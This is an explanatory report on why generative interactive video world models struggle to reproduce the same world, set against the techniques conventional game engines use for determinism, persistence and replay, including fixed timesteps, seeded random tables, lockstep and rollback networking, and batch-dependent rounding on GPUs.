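# Non-determinism in generative video models and its limits on reliable interactive content

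## What is a generated interactive world, and what would make it reliable?

An interactive video world model is a neural network that generates a playable scene as video. The player presses keys or moves a mouse, and the model generates the next few frames from those inputs and the previous frames, at or near playable speed. Nobody builds the scene in advance, and most such systems keep no list of its contents, so a corridor, a door and the room behind the door exist only as images.

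Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey of the field, distinguish these models from ordinary video generators by the way control enters. An ordinary generator turns one prompt into one finished clip. An interactive model runs in a closed loop: the user reacts to what has just appeared, and the reaction shapes what appears next. The survey writes one turn of the loop as

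*o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ₊₁ is the next observation, *H*ₜ the history of earlier frames and inputs, *a*ₜ the player's current input and *c*ₜ any further condition, such as a text prompt. The sign ~ carries much of the subject of this report. It means that the model defines a range of possible next frames, each more or less probable, and that the program draws one of them at random.

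The models of 2024 mostly imitated single games. DIAMOND generated Atari games and the shooter Counter-Strike, GameNGen generated DOOM, and Oasis, from autumn 2024, generated a version of Minecraft. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that looking straight up at the sky in Oasis could produce a brand new world. General models, which can start from any picture or description, soon followed. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 on 4 December 2024. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) presented its real-time successor in *Genie 3* on 5 August 2025. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) opened the next version to subscribers on 18 November 2026.

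### One key press through the loop

Single-game models remain useful for research, and one of them, MIRA, makes the loop easy to follow. It imitates Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in detail in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*. They trained it on 10,000 hours of matches between bots, using only the video and the key presses. They used the game's record of positions and scores only to evaluate the model.

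When a player presses a steering key, the program converts the key press into a list of numbers, which adjusts the calculation in every block of the network. The network also reads its context window, the part of the earlier video available to it. In MIRA, this window holds 20 latent frames. A latent frame is a compressed representation of the picture, and MIRA's contain about 192 times fewer numbers than the raw video. Each one represents two video frames, so the window covers two seconds of play. To save time, the program stores the network's intermediate values for these frames in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

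The program then adds one new latent frame to the window, and this frame consists entirely of random noise. Turning it into a picture is the work of diffusion. During training, the program takes a real latent frame *z* and mixes it with random noise *ε* in some proportion *τ*:

*z*(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*)·*ε* + *τ*·*z*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the clean frame. The network receives the mixture and predicts *z* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. When generating a new frame, the program has no *z*, so it starts with pure noise, computes the direction, moves the numbers some way along it, and repeats until *τ* reaches 1. Each repetition is a denoising step. Video models often need many steps, which is too slow for play, but *Light Interaction* (2026) describes training methods that make four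 or fewer practical.

A decoder now expands the finished latent frame into two video frames, and the player sees the car turn. The whole step takes roughly 70 milliseconds, less than the 100 milliseconds that two frames stay on screen at MIRA's 20 frames per second. The new latent frame enters the context window, the oldest one drops out, and the program adds the next frame of noise. This process is called autoregressive generation, in which the model produces the video piece by piece and each piece depends on the earlier ones. A MIRA session opens with a short clip of real gameplay so that the first generated pieces also have earlier frames to depend on.

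Other models follow the same scheme but generate video in larger chunks. Li and Chen (2026), in *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity*, timed Matrix-Game 2.0, which generates 12 video frames at once from three latent frames. On a consumer graphics card, each chunk took about 376 milliseconds, including three denoising steps and a further pass that writes the result into the KV cache. A key press that arrives just after a chunk has begun must therefore wait for the next one. Li and Chen also found that an empty input still triggers a full generation step, so the loop continues even when the player does nothing. The pseudocode in *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers* (2026) works one frame at a time, and likewise draws fresh noise for every frame and stores each result in the cache.

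The noise determines whatever the context window and the inputs leave open. It does not seem to be the counterpart of dice in a board game, since Hu and colleagues note that Rocket League is nearly deterministic once all four players' actions are given, yet every frame of MIRA begins as noise. Little is left open when a car rolls straight ahead across a visible pitch, but much more is when a player turns a corner for the first time, because many different rooms would fit the frames so far.

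Computers usually draw such noise from a pseudo-random generator, a routine whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise in the same order, but the resulting video can still differ depending on the hardware and software that process the noise.

The other source of trouble is the length of the context window. Shin, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *A Mesh to Remember*, report that most autoregressive video models keep 24 to 72 frames in the cache, or one to three seconds at 24 frames per second. The model has to reinvent anything that reappears after leaving the window. Some models, including Genie 3, reach further back, but the usual design keeps no other record. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to States*, describe the state of the world in such a design as existing only in a window of recent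 observations. *PlayGen2* (2026) notes that the model must then use those frames to preserve the geometry, keep track of every character and object, predict how they interact and supply their appearance, all at once.

The arrangement can work surprisingly well for things on screen. In one of MIRA's generated matches, the clock counts down from 4:41 to 4:33 over eight seconds, and in another, the score changes from 2–1 to 3–1 when the ball goes in. No variable stores the time or the score. The digits are part of the picture, which becomes part of the context for the next frame. However, much of what matters in a game is not displayed this way.

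### Four properties and one locked door

Suppose a player tries a door, finds it locked, spends half a minute looking for the key in other rooms, and then returns. Whether the door is locked is part of the world state, meaning the facts that hold at a given moment whether or not they are on screen. A conventional game would store it as a variable. In a model with a two-second window, every frame that showed the player failing to open the door has dropped out of the window long before the player comes back.

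The objection that non-determinism makes such models unsuitable for games could refer to several different problems with this door, so it helps to name each one.

| Property | What must hold for the door | What a tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same start and the same key presses always lead to the same door and the same outcome | Two separate runs |
| Consistency | On the player's return, the door has the same wood, the same handle and the same place in the wall | Two moments in one video |
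| Persistence | The door is still locked after half a minute out of view, and after the player quits and comes back, unless something in the world has unlocked it | A fact before and after an absence |
| Rule fidelity | The locked door stays shut without the key and opens with it | An outcome and the game's rules |

Other writers make similar distinctions. *Position* (2025), which proposes interactive video as the basis of future game engines, assigns memory, the dynamics of the world and the rules of play to separate modules. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish between how good a generated sequence looks, whether actions have legal consequences, and whether those consequences last. Their examples are a health bar that looks convincing but displays the wrong value, and an item that the player correctly picks up but the model no longer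 tracks on a later visit.

The four properties are separate in a strong sense: a world can have any one of them and lack the other three.

A deterministic generated world can still be inconsistent. For example, a locked oak door might reappear half a minute later as a steel door that stands ajar but does not move when pushed. If the seed, hardware and key presses are all fixed, every replay will contain these same errors.

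A world with only consistency would look more impressive in a demonstration, and it would get a perfect score on a test that compares only images. The oak door would look the same however often the player left and came back. But the handle would turn on some tries and stay locked on others, with or without the key, and a second run from the same starting point would produce a different door.

In a world with only persistence, a small program beside the model might record that the door is locked and keep that record while the player is away and after a restart. But the model draws a steel door where it had drawn an oak one, and the right key opens the lock on one try and fails on the next. Repeating the run gives a different sequence of successes and failures.

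The least obvious case is a world with rule fidelity alone, where each action has the outcome that the rules prescribe for the current state, but the state itself changes by chance. A locked door always resists and an unlocked one always opens, but a player who leaves a locked door may return to find it unlocked and made of different wood. A milder form of this occurs in practice in *State World Models* (2026), where ordinary code determines the outcome of each action. The outcome is always the same for a given program, state, action and set of suggestions that the code has accepted from a neural network. However, the generated pictures feed back into the state, so repeating a whole episode requires the same pictures as well as the same actions.

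Real systems have each property to some degree, so the pure cases mainly help in judging what a test result shows. Most current evidence is visual, and Luo and colleagues point out that success at recalling a view does not show that a model keeps an inventory or applies damage correctly. The importance of each property also depends on who is using the system. Someone who plays through a world once can see a door unlock itself but cannot notice a lack of determinism, which only appears when two runs are compared. A developer trying to reproduce a fault that a player has reported may well care more about determinism.

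### Change within a rollout and change between sessions

A rollout is one continuous run of generated video. During a rollout, the door can change while in view, as small errors accumulate from frame to frame (which researchers call drift), or while out of view, once the frames that showed it have left the context window. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists both problems among the model's limitations. It says that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs and when the user moves around the scene.

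A different problem arises between sessions. When the player quits, the server normally frees the memory that held the context window and the state of the random generator. If the next session starts from the original prompt, it has no record of the earlier door. Current sessions are also short. Li and Chen cite caps of five minutes for Oasis and 60 seconds for Project Genie, Google's public interface to its models, and Google DeepMind reports around a minute of continuous interaction for Genie 4. A game of ordinary length would have to span many sessions.

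Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that the server, not the model, causes much of this loss. A server can safely discard a language model's working memory because it can recompute it from the text. A world model's memory also depends on the random noise drawn during the run, which isn't contained in the prompt or the list of key presses. Lin tested the argument on Cosmos3, whose visible state is just the current image. He saved that image and the state of the random generator, steered the model somewhere else, then restored both and let the model continue. The new video matched an uninterrupted run byte for byte.

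Restoring only the image gave a similarity score of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect match. Restoring only the random generator's state gave 0.935, slightly below the 0.941 from restoring nothing, so the random state did not help without its matching image. The saved data took up 1.38 megabytes. Lin also exactly restored a model that works from a KV cache, which required about 1.67 gigabytes of saved data.

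An exact restore brings back the computation with its mistakes. If the lock had already dropped out of the context window when the player saved, it will still be missing after the restore. Lin acknowledges that a restore can be perfect to the byte and still return the wrong state. A saved world also doesn't change while the player is away. Lin's definition of persistence requires only that the saved state come back unaltered, whereas WRBench, a benchmark that tested 23 video models, requires the unseen part of a world to go on changing as it should. A locked door needs both kinds of persistence, because it should still be locked the next morning if nobody has touched it, but open if a guard in the game's story came by with the key during the night.

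## How do conventional game engines produce the same result each time, and when do they fail to?

Conventional game engines also turn key presses into pictures in a loop, many times a second, but they update a set of variables that hold the world state between the input and the picture. Li and colleagues call this the action-state-observation loop and illustrate it with a boss fight from *Black Myth: Wukong*, an action role-playing game.

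### From the attack key to the picture

When the player presses the attack key, the engine first reads the current state. It checks the player character's remaining stamina and whether the attack is still on cooldown, the enforced wait between uses. It also checks the boss's position and animation phase, because the boss is open to attack only in some phases. The engine then applies the combat rules to these values to determine the outcome, such as a miss, damage, an interrupted animation or the boss's change into its next form. It writes the outcome into the state before rendering the frames that show it.

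The same strike can therefore kill a boss with little health left but only wound a healthier one, even if the two scenes look alike until then. Li and colleagues note that models that learn a hidden state from video remain unreliable in such cases, because the video doesn't show what causes the visible change.

A conventional engine draws the picture from the game state, and none of its rules read the picture. If the graphics card drops a frame or draws the boss's armour in the wrong colour, the boss's health stays the same. In MIRA, by contrast, a misdrawn scoreboard becomes part of the context for the next frame.

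### What makes the update repeatable

An engine's loop fits the notation used earlier for the video model:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*o*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ₊₁)

Here *s* is the world state, *a* the player's input, *f* the rules of the game, and *g* the renderer, which produces the picture *o*. An equals sign replaces the ~ used for the video model. The equality holds only if *f* depends only on the state and the input, but in a real program the result can easily depend on other conditions in the computer running it.

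The most common cause of differing results is timing. An engine has to decide how much game time each update covers. In the simplest design, the character moves a set distance per frame. *Movement / Run physics in a fixed timestep*, a documentation page for the open-source engine Bevy, points out that the player then moves faster on faster machines. A program can instead measure how long the last frame took and advance the game by that amount. Fiedler's *Fix Your Timestep!* explains that this is still not good enough, because the behaviour of a physics simulation depends on the size of its steps, and with large steps fast objects can pass through walls. Two runs never have exactly the same frame times, so their results can differ.

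Fiedler's remedy is to make every step the same length, for example a hundredth of a second. The program adds the real time that has passed to a running total, performs as many whole steps as the total covers, and carries the remainder over to the next frame. With steps of that length, a game running at 60 frames per second performs one or two steps per frame. A slow computer goes through the same sequence of states but shows fewer of them. A program can catch up only so far after a slow frame, and the Unity engine's manual describes a maximum beyond which the engine no longer does so.

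Random numbers need similar care. DOOM's generator is simply a fixed table of 256 numbers in id Software's *m_random.c*. Each call moves one place along the table and returns the number there. After a reset, the first four draws are always 8, 109, 220 and 222.

In a toy game that uses this table, a monster has 20 health and the player presses the fire key three times. Each shot draws one number. If the number is 128 or more, the shot hits and removes 10 health. Otherwise, it misses.

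| Input | Draw in runs 1 and 2 | Monster's health | Draw in run 3 | Monster's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 20 | 109 | 20 |
| Fire | 109 | 20 | 220 | 10 |
| Fire | 220 | 10 | 222 | 0 |

The first two runs leave the monster alive with 10 health, and a thousand repeats would give the same result. In run 3, the program draws one extra number before the first shot, perhaps to vary the pitch of a sound. The monster dies, even though the rules, seed and key presses are unchanged. The runs will probably differ more from here, because the program draws numbers for the monster's moves only while the monster is alive.

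According to the DoomWiki article *Pseudorandom number generator*, DOOM keeps two separate positions in its table of pseudorandom numbers, one for events such as damage and the other for effects such as the pitch of sounds. Two players in different parts of a level hear different sounds, so with a single position their games would soon diverge. In a later version of the code, Killough (1998) gave each block of the program its own generator, noting that a single misplaced call in DOOM would disrupt all the random numbers.

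The order of operations matters for the same reason. If two monsters each draw a number, the result depends on which one goes first. Riot Games, the developer of the team battle game League of Legends, found code that sorted objects by their addresses in the computer's memory. These addresses can change from run to run, so the order of the updates could change too.

The remaining source of variation is the player's input, so a recording has to store each input together with the update in which it took effect. If a shot is fired one update later, the game may use a different random number for it, or a monster may have moved.

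### What developers do with a repeatable update

Replays are the most direct use of determinism. The DoomWiki article *Demo* describes DOOM's replay files, which store a short header naming the map and difficulty, followed by four bytes of input for each of the game's 35 updates per second, or about half a megabyte per hour of play. The engine reconstructs everything else, including positions and images, by playing the game again with those inputs. A replay works only with the version of the program that recorded it. Under another version, the character may walk into walls and shoot at random, so the developers had to re-record the built-in demonstrations as the engine changed.

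Multiplayer games can use the same principle to save bandwidth. *1500 Archers on a 28.8* (Bettner and Terrano, 2001) describes how the strategy game Age of Empires connected up to eight players over telephone modems. Sending the position, health and actions of every unit would have limited the game to 250 moving units. Instead, each computer ran the entire simulation and sent only its player's commands, a method known as lockstep. A turn typically lasted 200 milliseconds, and each command took effect two turns after the player gave it so that it could reach every machine in time. The factory-building game Factorio also uses lockstep. According to *Friday Facts #76* (Blue Cube, 2015), this made online play possible with hundreds of thousands of active objects, because players generate only a few hundred bytes per second however large the map is.

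A delay of a few hundred milliseconds is acceptable in a strategy game but ruins a fighting game. Many fighting games therefore use rollback, which is explained in the documentation for GGPO, a widely used software library. The program guesses the remote player's next input from the previous ones and carries on without waiting. If the real input arrives three frames later and differs from the guess, the program loads the state it saved before the mistake, reruns the three frames with the correct input without drawing them, and continues. It has to do all this before it draws the next frame. *8 Frames in 16ms* (Stallone, 2018) describes engine changes that let Mortal Kombat XL go back and simulate up to eight frames in 16 milliseconds.

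Infil (2019), in *Netcode*, reports that adding rollback to the finished Mortal Kombat X took about eight person-years, whereas the lead programmer of Skullgirls added it in about two weeks early in development. Infil also lists Rocket League, the game that MIRA imitates, as using rollback. Rocket League therefore has to save and reload its state during ordinary online play.

A repeatable generator can also replace stored content. The 1984 space game Elite computes its star systems from seed numbers, so it can rebuild a system whenever the player returns without storing a description of it. In a multiplayer game of Factorio, each player's computer generates new terrain separately, and the results have to match.

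Save files work differently and depend least on determinism. A save file stores the values of the variables at one moment, including whether the door is locked, and loading it restores them. The engine does not have to repeat the events that led to the door being locked. Factorio combines both methods when someone joins a game in progress. The new player downloads the current game, loads it and then catches up with what has happened since, which can take minutes on a large map (Rseding, 2024, *Friday Facts #415*).

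However, a save restores only what it contains. Box2D's developer (2024) warns that returning all objects in this two-dimensional physics library to their earlier positions and speeds does not guarantee that the simulation will continue the same way, because the library also holds internal data that it cannot roll back. Lin had a similar problem in his tests on Cosmos3 when he restored the image without the state of the random generator. This hardly matters for an ordinary save. A stack of crates may fall a little differently after loading, but the save still restores details such as whether a door is locked.

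Hoskinson's *Deterministic Data Recovery* describes how Riot uses determinism to let officials rewind a professional League of Legends match after a fault. A tool replays the recorded inputs on a new server up to the chosen moment, often reaching the fortieth minute of a match in less than three minutes. The same recordings serve as automated tests. Riot replayed 2,000 to 3,000 real games a day and compared logs of the game state to find the first difference.

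One of these differences appeared in only about one game in 5,000. Hoskinson recounts how the team traced it to a variable that the program used before giving it a value. To find which of about 580,000 coordinate records created during the replay was responsible, the team deliberately put a bad value into the later records, checked whether the fault appeared, and halved the range each time. The search took about twenty replays of six seconds each. It would have failed if the replays had also differed for other reasons.

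### Where real engines diverge

Riot made its existing game server deterministic, which took several engineers almost a year. They found six separate clock systems in its code. They kept variable frame times instead of switching to a fixed time step, and stored the frame times in the recording as another input. They left some parts, such as the network code, non-deterministic because those parts did not affect play.

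Rounding is the best-known obstacle to producing the same result each time. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding alone does not make a program non-deterministic. The same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors every time if it performs the operations in the same order. Differences arise when a different compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) rearranges the calculation, or when the calculation moves to another type of processor, such as a graphics processor.

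How serious this problem is depends on how much effort a developer makes to avoid it. Fiedler, in *Deterministic Lockstep*, calls it almost impossible to guarantee identical results across compilers, operating systems and processors. But the developer of Box2D has achieved it for three compilers and two families of processors, with no noticeable loss of speed. He turned off two kinds of compiler optimisation and replaced a trigonometric function that gave different answers on different platforms with his own version. Fiedler's claim therefore seems too strong for software designed to be deterministic, though it is a fair warning to anyone who uses a physics library without modifying it. Even Box2D needs constant checking, so an automated test runs on every proposed change to the code. It lets a set of hinged objects fall and confirms that they come to rest after the same number of steps,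 in exactly the same positions.

Dividing work among several processor cores can also make results vary. In a physics engine, each core may look for objects that have just touched and add them to a shared list. The cores run at slightly different speeds each time, so the order of the list changes, which changes the result of the collision calculation. Box2D avoids this by having each core record the contacts it finds in its own list, then merging the lists in a set order.

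Such faults can stay hidden for years. Rseding describes a Factorio bug that made computers with different numbers of cores generate slightly different terrain. It had been in the game since July 2017 but appeared only when player-made mods made an unusual combination of requests. Some physics libraries produce varying results by design. Fiedler found that the Open Dynamics Engine shuffles the order of its calculations at random to improve stability. Setting the random seed to the current frame number before each step made its results repeatable on the same machine.

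Chance and colleagues tested how consistently a commercial engine repeats a scene by running six short scenes 1,000 times each in CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, with a fixed time step. Scenes with only pedestrians matched to within a billionth of a millimetre, whether or not the pedestrians collided. Cars were much less repeatable. The standard deviation in position reached 31 centimetres in a scene where two cars collided and 59 centimetres in one where a car hit a pedestrian.

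Results varied more when the computer was busy. When the researchers kept the processor load at or below 75 per cent and ignored everything after a collision, the spread stayed under one centimetre in every scene. The engine's settings for greater determinism made no significant difference in preliminary tests. The study used Unreal Engine 4.22, which is now an old version, and created the high loads artificially, so the exact distances are a poor guide to how a current game would behave. The rarity of some failures is more generally relevant. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than ten centimetres. A developer who repeated that scene ten times would very likely have concluded that it was deterministic.

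### Why the games stay reliable anyway

Most players never notice any of this, because most games keep one authoritative copy of the game state and do not depend on two computers calculating the same result. Blue Cube remarks that in a regular game nobody cares if an enemy's health is 0.0001 per cent off or a rocket explodes slightly too far to the left. In the usual online shooter, a central server holds the authoritative copy. Each player's computer predicts what will happen so that the game feels responsive, then adjusts its own copy when the server's version arrives, so any difference between the two lasts only until the next correction.

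Lockstep games lack this protection. No computer receives another's state, so small errors remain and grow until the players are effectively in different games. Bettner and Terrano give the example of a deer that one computer placed slightly differently when it created the map. On that computer, the deer grazed in a slightly different spot, and minutes later a villager missed it with his spear. The two computers then had different totals for a player's food. Age of Empires could detect such a mismatch but not repair it, so it stopped the game.

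A single-player game has only one copy of its state, so there is no other copy it has to match. Its crates may tumble differently from one run to the next without affecting a locked door, because the lock is a separate variable that only a few specific lines of code can change. Rounding errors cannot gradually turn "locked" into "unlocked". They can sometimes change whether an event happens, for instance if a crate rolls onto a pressure plate in one run and stops just short in another. Even then, the game applies its rule to the crate's actual position and keeps the result. Such a game lacks determinism but still has persistence and rule fidelity, as defined earlier.

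Stored state doesn't protect against mistakes in the rules. Riot first used its rewind tool on stage in 2017, after a bug let a computer-controlled soldier block a player's most powerful attack. A deterministic engine reproduces that kind of bug faithfully, which is unpleasant for players but makes the bug easier to fix. The year Riot spent on its server suggests that determinism matters, at least for a game with professional competitions. Chance and colleagues suggest that games don't need it, partly because game developers don't place a high priority on finding and fixing every bug.

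### Dice rolls and accidents

Plenty of variation in games is deliberate. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes an experiment in which every entry in DOOM's random table had the same value. The shotgun's pellets no longer spread out, so it behaved like a sniper rifle, and each kind of monster had only one death sound. The code commentary *Generating random numbers* explains that Elite adds a random element to its market prices so that prices in a star system are never exactly the same, even though the system itself comes from a fixed seed.

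A game can use designed randomness of this kind and still be deterministic. The spread of DOOM's shotgun is unpredictable to the player but identical in every replay, because the numbers come from a table that starts at the same place. By contrast, the faulty variable in League of Legends made the result vary between runs where no designer had intended chance.

A random result in a game is deliberate, rather than accidental, if a rule calls for it. The rule fixes when the roll happens and which results are possible, and the game must then keep the result. For example, a level generator might randomly lock the front door when generating a house. If the player walks away and comes back, rolling again would be an error, even with the same odds.

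An interactive video world model generates every frame from random noise. The program doesn't distinguish the random draws that should decide chance events in the game, such as dice rolls, from the other draws unless ordinary code handles those events, as it can in *State World Models*.

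## Why can the same prompt, seed and inputs produce a different world?

An interactive video world model draws random noise for every chunk of video, so a second run shows a different world unless the program draws the same noise again. Even with identical noise, the calculation that turns it into a picture can give slightly different results depending on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. The player's inputs can also reach the model at a different moment.

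### Random noise and the seed

Whether the program needs more noise after the start of a chunk depends on the sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps. Some samplers follow a fixed path from the noise to the picture. Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Action Forcing*, write such a path as

d*x* = *v*(*x*, *t*, *c*, *a*) d*t*

where *x* is the partly denoised chunk, *t* how far the denoising has got, *c* the earlier frames, *a* the player's action, and *v* the direction that the network computes. The equation has no random term, so the starting noise, the context and the action settle the result.

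Other samplers add new noise between steps. The network roughly estimates the finished chunk, the program mixes noise into that estimate, and the network estimates again from the result. Fast models with only a few steps often work this way. With half-second chunks and three denoising steps per chunk, a minute of play takes 120 draws of noise if the sampler follows a fixed path and 360 if it adds noise between steps.

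Setting the seed repeats all of these draws in the same order, just as DOOM's table of numbers starts again after a reset. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put this formally for language-model agents, and the same reasoning applies to video. As long as the state of the random generator is open, the next frames are a random draw, which the first section of this report wrote with the sign ~. Once that state, *R*ₜ, is fixed as well, the sign becomes an equals sign:

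*o*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

According to Hydari and Iqbal, the same prompt, seed and inputs produce the same world only if the model's weights, context, sampling procedure and numerical environment also stay the same, and a seed controls none of these.

The seed can matter a good deal to a single player even when it hardly affects a model's average score. *GameWeaver* (2026) generated video from the same 20 Minecraft starting frames and prompts under six seeds. The average consistency score ranged from 0.102 to 0.123 across the seeds (lower is better), a spread of 0.021. The score for a typical input varied more than twice as much, by 0.057 between its best and worst seeds.

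Reusing a seed often reproduces the same video. *Motion Without State* (2026) reran several video models with unchanged seeds. LTX-2.3, LTX-2.5 and MiniMax-H3 reproduced their frames exactly, and 33 of 36 reruns of Cosmos 3 Nano gave identical files. Seedance ignored the seed, and Wan 3.0 did not reproduce its videos when given the same one. Both are commercial services, and a developer who rents a model from such a service cannot use the seed to repeat a run.

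Those models generate finished clips, but Li and Chen obtained a similar result with Matrix-Game 2.0, which is interactive. They ran sessions with the same seed on separate graphics processors (GPUs) of the same design, and all 12 chunks they compared were identical bit for bit. One pair of sessions stayed identical even while other heavy work ran on the same hardware. A seed can therefore make a generated world repeatable on a machine whose software does not change.

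### Why the order of a sum matters

When a seed fails to do this, the cause is often rounding. Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can store are 8 apart. The result of a sum can therefore depend on where the brackets go:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

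In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −99,999,999. The computer can't store that number, so it rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. The hardware is working correctly in both cases.

Neural networks often use coarser formats. The popular 16-bit format bf16 keeps only eight binary digits, so it cannot store the number 257 and rounds it to 256 or 258. Networks also add far more numbers, since each value in a matrix multiplication can be a sum of thousands of terms. In an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

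The GPU routines (called kernels) that a language model uses to generate text normally combine their partial sums in a set order, even if the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable one. Thinking Machines Lab showed that core timing, a popular explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs, is mostly not the cause in language models, though it can be in a physics engine. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

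That order depends on how many people are using the server, because it saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can calculate whole sums on its own when the batch is large, but this would leave many cores idle when the batch is small, so the kernel then splits each sum between several cores. A sum of 1,000 terms might become four sums of 250 terms, which the GPU then adds together, so the rounding happens in different places. The server would give the same answers again for exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot see the other requests, so the result seems to vary at random.

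A kernel without this problem is called batch-invariant. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define the property as follows. Suppose the same request *x* is at position *i* in batch *B* and at position *j* in batch *B*′. The kernel *K* is batch-invariant if

*K*(*B*)ᵢ = *K*(*B*′)ⱼ

to the last bit, for every request and every pair of batches that contain it. Neither the size of the batch nor the other requests in it may have any effect. Of 83 published AI-written kernels to which the definition applies, 19 violated it. The code of one such kernel calculates the number of pieces in each sum directly from the batch size.

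Thinking Machines Lab also gave a language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

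### Six image models, alone and in a batch

In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues looked for the same effect in text-to-image models. They tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive models, which build an image token by token. They used three types of GPU and up to 100 prompts per set. Keeping the prompt and seed fixed, they generated each image twice alone, then twice within the same batch, usually of eight.

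Every exact repeat gave an identical image, so no hidden randomness remained. Yet for five of the six models, generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed it in nearly every case. The table shows the average similarity between the two versions for the largest set of prompts, measured on the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical. The 8-bit formats compress the model's numbers further to save memory and time.

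| Model | Type | Similarity in bf16 | Similarity in 8-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | 1.000 (every image identical) | 1.000 (int8), 0.686 (fp8) |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 | 0.999 (int8), 0.893 (fp8) |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.876 | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.875 | 0.863 (fp8) |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregressive | 0.598 | 0.597 (int8) |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Autoregressive | 0.400–0.435 | – |

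In most cases, the batched image was different but just as good. The exceptions could cause problems in games. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone, but drew wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch. In MIRA, an error like that would change the score.

The difference between the two 8-bit formats probably comes from how the models use them. The int8 versions compressed only the stored weights and still calculated in bf16. The fp8 versions changed the calculation and could use one scaling factor for the whole batch, in which case one user's image affects the rounding of another's. Conde and colleagues offer this as a plausible but unproven explanation, and it does not fit Emu3.5 well.

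They did trace the first difference in Janus-Pro to a step that rescales the values inside the network. When they ran that step separately for 62 positions, the batch changed the result at one of them, in 11 of 8,192 values, by less than 0.001. Correcting a single step did not make a whole model batch-invariant.

These numbers probably overstate the effect on ordinary pictures, because many of the prompts asked for fine stripes and grids, where small numerical changes are easiest to see. The study also tested only still images. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test that fixes the seed and varies the batch size on video models. The closest evidence is Li and Chen's remark that runs of Matrix-Game 2.0 no longer matched exactly when several sessions were processed in one batch, though the difference was not visible in the output.

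It is hard to predict from the image models how other video models would behave. A video world model uses diffusion within each chunk, like the less sensitive models in the table, but it also conditions each chunk on the earlier ones. Conde and colleagues suspect that this kind of sequential generation made the autoregressive models so sensitive.

Batching may also be less of a problem for video in practice. According to *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026), video diffusion models typically process one request at a time, since a single video is already a very long sequence. Li and Chen found that batching four sessions increased a GPU's total output by only 16 per cent, while each step took 3.5 times as long. They also report that World Labs, which develops world models, gives each interactive stream its own GPU.

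### Hardware, updates and late key presses

Even with exclusive use of a GPU, repeating a run on a different kind of GPU can change the result. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that software libraries select different kernels for different GPU designs. The circuits that multiply matrices also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. They ran seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA designs, with identical inputs and 32-bit arithmetic. With the standard library, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, at least 88 per cent of the values differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

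Such differences can become visible in a finished image. Batching in bf16 barely affected FLUX 3 Klein, but when Conde and colleagues generated its images one at a time on two different GPUs, the average similarity between the two GPUs' images was only 0.699.

Software updates have similar effects. New weights in effect create a different model, so an old seed supplies the same noise but no longer produces the same video. Smaller software changes are harder to notice. Li and Chen lost their exact match when another installation inadvertently replaced cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, with an older version. The video still looked normal, and only a comparison of the bytes revealed the change.

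The model may receive a different prompt even when the user enters the same one. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone raised the share of prompts with differing answers by up to 37.6 percentage points, which looked just like a hardware effect. Some video generators also rewrite the user's prompt before using it. *Motion Without State* turned this feature off for every open model it tested.

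The timing of inputs can also change the result in an interactive model, which isn't a factor in image generators. Suppose chunks start every 400 milliseconds, as in Li and Chen's set-up. A key press 390 milliseconds into the session affects the second chunk, but one at 410 milliseconds doesn't take effect until the third. Pressing the key 20 milliseconds later therefore delays its effect by 400 milliseconds. If the key turns the camera at 90 degrees per second, that delay puts the view 36 degrees off.

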